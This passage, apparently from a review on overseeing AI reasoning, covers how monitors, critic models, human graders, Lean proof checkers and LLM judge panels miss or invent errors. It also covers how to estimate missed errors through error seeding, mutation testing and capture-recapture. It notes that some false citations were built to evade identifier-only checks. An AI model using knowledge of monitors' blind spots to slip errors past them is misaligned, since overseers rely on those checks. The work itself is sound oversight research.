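The average false-alarm rate was still about the same as when monitors read whole solutions, so the method's lower accuracy came mainly from missed errors. False-alarm rates varied widely between monitors. Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged 3.3% of sound solutions with this method, while DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged about 82% and would interrupt almost everything it monitored.

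Step-by-step checking can also blame the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a mistake may first become visible well after the step that caused it. If a trace uses the 20% discount and a later line mentions the real discount of 25%, a local check may flag the later line, even though that line is correct. A checker that finds a conflict should compare both figures with the original problem before deciding which step is wrong.

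### Help from critics

A human grader may lack the knowledge to find an error, or may stop looking after finding one. A critic model, which lists possible faults for the grader, could help with both problems. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes earlier work in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critique.

The best-known early trial was OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. McAleese and colleagues found that it caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. It also invented more faults than people did. Versions that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also made more false claims.

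Contractors who started from the critic's draft could delete its mistakes. Their reviews were more complete than those of unassisted contractors. They listed fewer invented or trivial faults than the critic did, but more than unassisted contractors did.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first grader had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second grader checked answers rated flawless but had no critique to read, the figure was 6%. The comparison overstates how much a critique helps someone judge a given answer, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious ones. Some contractors may also have accepted a criticism too readily.

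More recent trials suggest that graders benefit more from evidence than from a model's verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 it was least confident about. People did better than the AI on those 280, so the researchers tested which parts of its output would help the workers.

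Showing people only search results and quotations raised their average accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The main results do not separate missed errors from false alarms.

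In a later round with more experienced workers, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. Practice may also explain part of the study's main result. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with assisted people's ratings of the remaining cases gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no assistance. But the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round, and by the last round the version without assistance had reached 90.3%.

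Experts who check an AI's judgements also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had changed some of the ratings to be wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 1.1. They often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

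Graders who read the same critique may end up with the same opinion. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people each rated a paper based on the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to show that the critique caused the agreement. If it did, the graders would also tend to miss whatever the critique missed, and adding more graders would help little.

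Using different critics could reduce that risk. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found that different models caught surprisingly different ones. The first set of errors was too easy to catch. Making harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, which fits the prediction that omissions are hard to catch. The study did not measure false alarms, and combining several critics' lists would also combine their false alarms.

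A second check can filter out some of those invented errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that a model trained only to predict experts' scores for proofs can score well while describing errors that are not there. Its developers therefore trained another model to judge whether each reported issue exists and justifies the score. *CAPE* (2025) reports that a similar check reduced invented issues from 19% to 4%. The second model can also reject real faults, so a fair test would count those too.

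A person can check a critique of an answer, which may be easier than checking the answer itself. In one trial in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were right 53.1% of the time when they judged AI answers to Chinese university entrance mathematics, and 56.3% of the time when they judged critiques of those answers. The gain was small, and accuracy was low at both stages.

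### Letting a program check the logic

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the assumptions and earlier results by fixed rules. It applies the same rules to familiar-looking and strange steps, so whether it catches an error doesn't depend on how noticeable the error is. It also catches missing steps, because it rejects a conclusion unless the proof supplies everything the conclusion needs.

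In the notebook problem, a formal version of the shop's rule would allow the discount only for orders of at least ten, so a proof that the total is £41 must show that 12 is at least 10. Lean can prove this automatically, and it accepts a claim without proof only where the file uses "sorry", a temporary placeholder for a missing proof. The automated verifier in *Ax-Prover* (2025) therefore accepts a file only if it compiles without serious errors and contains no "sorry".

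The program cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone mistakenly writes the discount as 20%, Lean will accept a valid proof that the notebooks cost £43.40. A person must still compare each assumption, definition and conclusion with what the problem's author intended, and a plausible substitution is as easy to miss there as elsewhere. In advanced mathematics, a single definition can depend on many others, which the reader must compare too.

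*ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, includes an audit for a related error, in which a checking program tests something other than the original problem. The benchmark uses Python programs to check whether a model's construction meets a problem's conditions. A language model helps compare the original problem with each stage leading to the program, and the developers correct any mismatch. This makes the comparison more systematic, but the language model could miss the same subtle differences as a human reader.

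A formal proof also does not show that the original trace was sound. The person or model translating the trace may fill a gap or correct a slip, as GPT-6 Astra did when it supplied the missing equation in Jeff's problem, and Lean then confirms the repaired argument. A failed translation doesn't prove that the original argument was wrong, because the translator may have been unable to express it. Many traces, including those about moral questions or an agent's plans, have no agreed formal version.

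### A protocol for one trace

The procedure below combines these changes. Its example is the notebook trace that applies the 25% discount without establishing that the order qualifies. The studies tested some parts of the procedure separately, but not the whole. For routine work, a checker could skip steps 4, 6 and 8, which require extra solutions, a second checker or a formal proof.

| Step | Applied to the notebook trace | Tested or inferred |
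|---|---|---|
| 1. Withhold the reference answer. | The checker sees the problem and the trace, but does not know that £41 is correct. | Tested with monitors on physics solutions |
| 2. Before reading the trace, list what the problem requires. | The discount is 25% and needs an order of at least ten. Delivery costs £5. | Inferred from the Moses experiments and from wrong plans carried out correctly |
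| 3. Read the whole trace with a list of error types. | Step 2 applies the discount without establishing that the order qualifies, which is an omission. | Tested with a model judging moral reasoning; inferred for people and for mathematics |
| 4. Compare the trace with separate attempts at the problem. | Another solution first notes that 12 is more than 10. | Tested with model raters reading rewritten explanations; inferred for direct comparison |
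| 5. Trace each fault to its source, then record the verdict, step and reason. | "Step 2, omission. The problem supplies the missing fact, so the discount is correct." | Recording a verdict and step tested with monitors; tracing the source inferred |
| 6. Ask a second checker whether the fault exists. | The second checker confirms that the step is missing and that the gap does not change the price. | Tested for models that check proofs; inferred for this use |
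| 7. Reveal the answer, which may add an alarm but not remove one. | The answer matches, but the omission stays on record. With the 20% discount, the answer of £43.40 would raise a separate alarm. | Revealing the answer tested; the rule against removing alarms inferred |
| 8. If a mistake would be costly, write a formal proof and compare its statement with the problem. | Lean requires a proof that 12 is at least 10. A person confirms the 25%, the minimum of ten and the £5. | The program's check follows from how Lean works; how reliably people catch a wrong statement is untested here |

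## Methods for estimating what checkers miss

A checker that reports 12 errors may have found nearly all the errors in the work or fewer than half. Anyone relying on that work needs an estimate of how many the checker missed, which its reports alone cannot provide. One way to estimate this is to test the checker on errors whose locations are already known and count how many it finds.

### Error seeding

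In error seeding, an overseer plants S errors in the work, keeps a list of them, and passes the work to a checker who does not have the list. If the checker finds s of the planted errors, its hit rate on them is s/S. Suppose it also finds n natural errors. If it catches natural errors at the same rate, then:

estimated total of natural errors = n ÷ (s/S) = nS/s

Suppose a checker finds 16 of 20 planted errors, along with 12 natural ones. If it catches natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, there are about 12 × 20/16 = 15 natural errors in total, so it missed about three.

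Chance alone makes this estimate rough. Finding 16 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which would put the estimated total between 13 and 21. Planting 200 errors and finding 160 would narrow that range to 14–16.

A larger problem is that natural errors may be harder to notice than planted ones. If the checker catches only 40% of the natural errors, the 12 it found are part of a total of 12/0.4 = 30, so 18 remain instead of three. Planted errors need to be as hard to notice as natural ones, because planting more easy ones would only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

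The formula also fails when the checker finds no natural errors, because it then estimates a total of zero whatever the hit rate. A checker with an 80% hit rate would miss two out of two errors only 4% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that there is at most one. If the hit rate were 40%, the checker would miss five out of five errors 8% of the time.

### Planted citations of different kinds

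*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models recognise false academic citations. It used false citations obtained in four ways, so readers can see how much a seeding estimate depends on the kind of error planted.

| Citations | Number | Flagged by GPT-5.1 | Flagged by Qwen3-235B | Flagged by DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, built to evade checks | 60 | 100% | 91.7% | 100% |
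| False, collected from real incidents | 46 | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| False, made by altering a real citation | 410 | 84.6% | 86.6% | 93.7% |
| False, written by a model | 90 | 65.6% | 73.0% | 72.2% |
| Genuine | 513 | 41.1% | 53.3% | 70.2% |

The citations built to evade checks were the easiest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek to catch, so a trick aimed at one kind of checker can be obvious to another. Some of these citations attached an invented title and authors to a real paper's identifier, which would fool a program that checks only whether the identifier exists.

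GPT-5.1 caught 59 of the 90 model-written citations and missed 31. An overseer who had planted only the evasive kind would have seen a hit rate of 100%, estimated a total of 59, and concluded that GPT-5.1 had missed none. Planting altered citations would have given an estimate of 70, which is still 20 too low.

The high hit rates on real incidents do not show that natural errors are easy to catch, because someone had already caught the errors in this sample. The real incidents also tended to contain more mistakes than the altered citations. Among the publicly released entries, 79% of the real incidents had more than one wrong field, compared with 13% of the altered citations.

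False alarms add to the problem. DeepSeek flagged 72.2% of the model-written citations but also 70.2% of the genuine ones, so its d′ for this kind of error was only about 0.06. In practice, an overseer would have to confirm each reported error before counting it in n.

Planted errors need checking too, because a checker that correctly accepts a mislabelled item is scored as having missed an error. Kim and colleagues found that 23 of the model-written citations they had labelled false referred to real papers.

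Subtle alterations were the hardest to catch. The median model caught 67% of near-miss titles, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need", and 52% of citations with another paper's authors, but at least 81% of every other main type of alteration.

An overseer can allow for such differences by making a separate estimate for each kind of error. Suppose a checker finds 9 of 10 blatant planted errors and 3 of 10 subtle ones, along with 6 blatant and 6 subtle natural errors. Pooling the two kinds gives a hit rate of 60% and an estimated total of 20 natural errors. Separate estimates give about 7 blatant errors and 20 subtle ones, for a total of 27. This still leaves out any kind of error that the overseer did not think to plant.

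### Clues left by planting

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, altered single figures in the financial statements of large American companies and asked models whether the statements were consistent. Some edits left a clue. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which looks odd in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions.

Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 planted errors when unrounded decimals in the altered figures offered a clue. After Panda rounded those figures, the model caught 79%. It raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered statements in either test. An overseer who used only the unrounded figures would have concluded that the model missed nothing. Rounding lowered Qwen3-235B's hit rate by about 10 percentage points but did not change Llama 4 Maverick's.

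Many of the other models got high hit rates by flagging almost everything. Nine of the fourteen complete model runs flagged 95–100% of the unaltered statements, and seven of those flagged every statement they read. On planted errors alone, those seven runs would score higher than a careful checker that found 79% of the errors, so a seeding test also needs sound statements.

In most of GPT-4.1's false alarms, the arithmetic was correct. For Cisco's statement, the model added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The total included other assets that the statement didn't list. Panda notes that the prompt may have encouraged this, because its checklist gave simplified versions of the subtotals.

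### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, software engineers test a set of checks by automatically making small changes to a program and seeing whether the checks detect them. Hu and colleagues could use this method to test their audit of security reasoning because a program can precisely edit the structured records that the audit reads.

The researchers defined 13 kinds of edit, such as deleting a step, reversing the order of two changes in memory, or flipping the verdict. Each edit targeted one of the audit's eight checks. Where possible, they started with records in which the audit had found no errors, and they counted an edit as caught only if the targeted check flagged an error.

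The program-based checks caught every reference to an undeclared execution path, every wrongly ordered change and every contradictory verdict. They caught only 59–71% of missing or added steps in the detailed results, depending on the type of vulnerability, although the paper's text gives 91.5%. A check that used a language model to find unsupported assumptions caught between 20% and 100% of them, depending on the model and the vulnerability.

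These hit rates would be a poor basis for estimating how many natural errors the audit misses, because the researchers designed each edit to match a check. They tested whether the categories were realistic by asking three models to list errors in 3,000 unedited records, without showing the models the categories. All but 21 of the 41,365 reported errors fit the categories. This suggests the edits cover the right kinds of error, but not that they are as subtle as natural ones. The list would also omit any error that none of the three models noticed.

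Hu and colleagues based their false-alarm rates on alarms from checks that an edit had not targeted, so the rates don't measure the share of sound records that the audit would flag.

Mutation testing is more useful for finding a checker's weaknesses than for showing that it is reliable. A checker that misses clumsy planted errors will probably miss subtler natural ones of the same kind, but a high score on clumsy errors is little evidence that it would catch the subtler ones.

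### Test images in baggage screening

Airports use a form of error seeding called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or other banned item to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener then learns whether they spotted it. This measures screeners' performance and also makes targets more common, which could counteract the low-prevalence effect.

Routine screening cannot show whether test images help people find real threats, because a missed weapon usually leaves no record. The closest laboratory evidence comes from Wolfe and colleagues, who tried bursts of frequent targets. These helped people find targets but also caused more false alarms. However, the bursts were separate from the main search, while test images are scattered through real work.

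In the earlier worked example of rare targets, if test images fully reversed the shift in the screener's threshold, the false alarm rate would rise from 0.8% to 7%, adding about 620 unnecessary searches per 10,000 bags.

Occasional images may have much less effect, because adding one to every fiftieth bag raises the share of bags with a target to only about 2%, which is still rare by the laboratory experiments' standards.

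Planted errors could also help people who read long runs of mostly sound reasoning traces. For a model monitor with no memory of earlier traces, they would only measure its performance.

### Overlap between two checkers

An overseer can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by giving the same work to two checkers. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves a version of a method that the mathematician George Pólya proposed in the 1970s. Suppose there are e errors and two proofreaders catch shares p and q of them. The first finds a ≈ pe errors and the second finds b ≈ qe. If they work independently, both find c ≈ pqe of the same errors, so:

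estimated total = ab/c ≈ (pe × qe)/(pqe) = e

If one reader finds 30 errors, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24/18 = 40. The two lists contain 36 different errors, so about four remain undetected. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch again.

With 100 errors and two independent readers who each catch 80%, the estimate is usually within about five of the true number. But in Klazar's model, a reader is as likely to catch any one error as any other. When some errors are subtler than others, the estimate can be badly wrong even if the readers never communicate. In the example below, each reader catches 90% of the noticeable errors and 10% of the subtle ones.

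| Errors | Actual number | Found by each reader | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticeable | 60 | 54 | 48.6 |
| Subtle | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 49 |

The estimate is 58 × 58/49, or about 69 errors. The readers have found 67 different errors between them, so only two seem to remain, when there are actually 33. The overlap is large because both readers find the same errors easy. If both missed all the subtle errors, the estimate would be 60, and nothing would indicate that the other 40 existed.

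The set of 606 false citations is a real example. Qwen3-235B caught about 521 of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about 552, and 30 escaped both. The two models therefore caught about 497 of the same citations, which gives an estimated total of 579. An overseer would conclude that about three false citations had escaped both models, a tenth of the true number.

The estimate can also be too high, if each checker tends to catch what the other misses. But two people or two language models reading the same trace are more likely to miss the same errors, which makes the estimate too low, so an overseer should usually treat it as a minimum. Pairing a reader with a different kind of checker, such as a program that recalculates the arithmetic, should reduce this bias for errors that both can detect.

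### What a panel of judges is worth

Shared blind spots also limit the value of adding more checkers. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is worth n independent votes if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and only one vote if all the judges make the same errors (ρ = 1). The formula comes from comparing the variance of the average of n correlated votes with the variance of the average of independent votes.

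*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges were worth two votes, which means that 1 + 8ρ = 9/2, so ρ is about 0.44. *Checking the Checkers*, a review, reports this finding and calls the judges "frontier", but the panel included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were no longer leading models by 2026.

Kohli tested nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. In another test, the models chose the better of two answers. The correlation there was 0.440, which makes the panel worth 1.99 votes.

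In the main test, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

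Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items that divided them. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Judges from different companies were still correlated. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and a panel made up of the best judge from each family was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456. With a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 independent votes.

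More sophisticated ways of combining the votes also helped little. Both Kohli and the review say they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, though that limit applies only to the methods Kohli considered stable. Another method closed 20.6% of the gap on one data set but did worse than a simple majority on another.

"Two votes" describes how reliable the combined vote is, but an overseer may instead want to investigate whenever any judge objects. An error then escapes only if every judge misses it. The judges in the main test were wrong about 32% of the time on average, so two independent judges would both be wrong on about 10.5% of items, while all nine were wrong on 5.1%. Adding judges can therefore still catch more errors under this rule, although it also adds false alarms. None of Kohli's tests involved finding errors in reasoning traces, so the correlation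 between judges' errors could be higher or lower for that task.

### Errors in work that has passed

To decide whether to release checked work, an overseer needs the error rate in what the checker passed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for answers that nobody reviews further:

remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − hit rate) / (1 − share sent for review)

In the earlier example, where 1% of 10,000 traces were flawed, a checker with an 80% hit rate flagged 1,070 of them. If all of those go to review, 20 flawed traces remain among the other 8,930, an error rate of about 0.22% (1% × 0.2/0.893). If testing on planted errors had inflated the hit rate and it was really 40%, 60 flawed traces would remain, a rate of about 0.67%. The remaining error rate depends just as much on the original one, so a result from one set of traces does not apply to another with more or fewer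 errors.

An overseer can estimate the rate of remaining errors by having an expert examine a random sample of the traces that passed. Any errors in the sample are natural, so the overseer doesn't need to imitate how noticeable real errors are. But when errors are rare, the sample has to be large. If the expert finds no errors in 300 traces, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Experts needed two and a half hours per solution to label olympiad mathematics, and at that pace 300 traces would take 750 hours. The expert will also miss some subtle errors, so it would help to plant a few in the sample.
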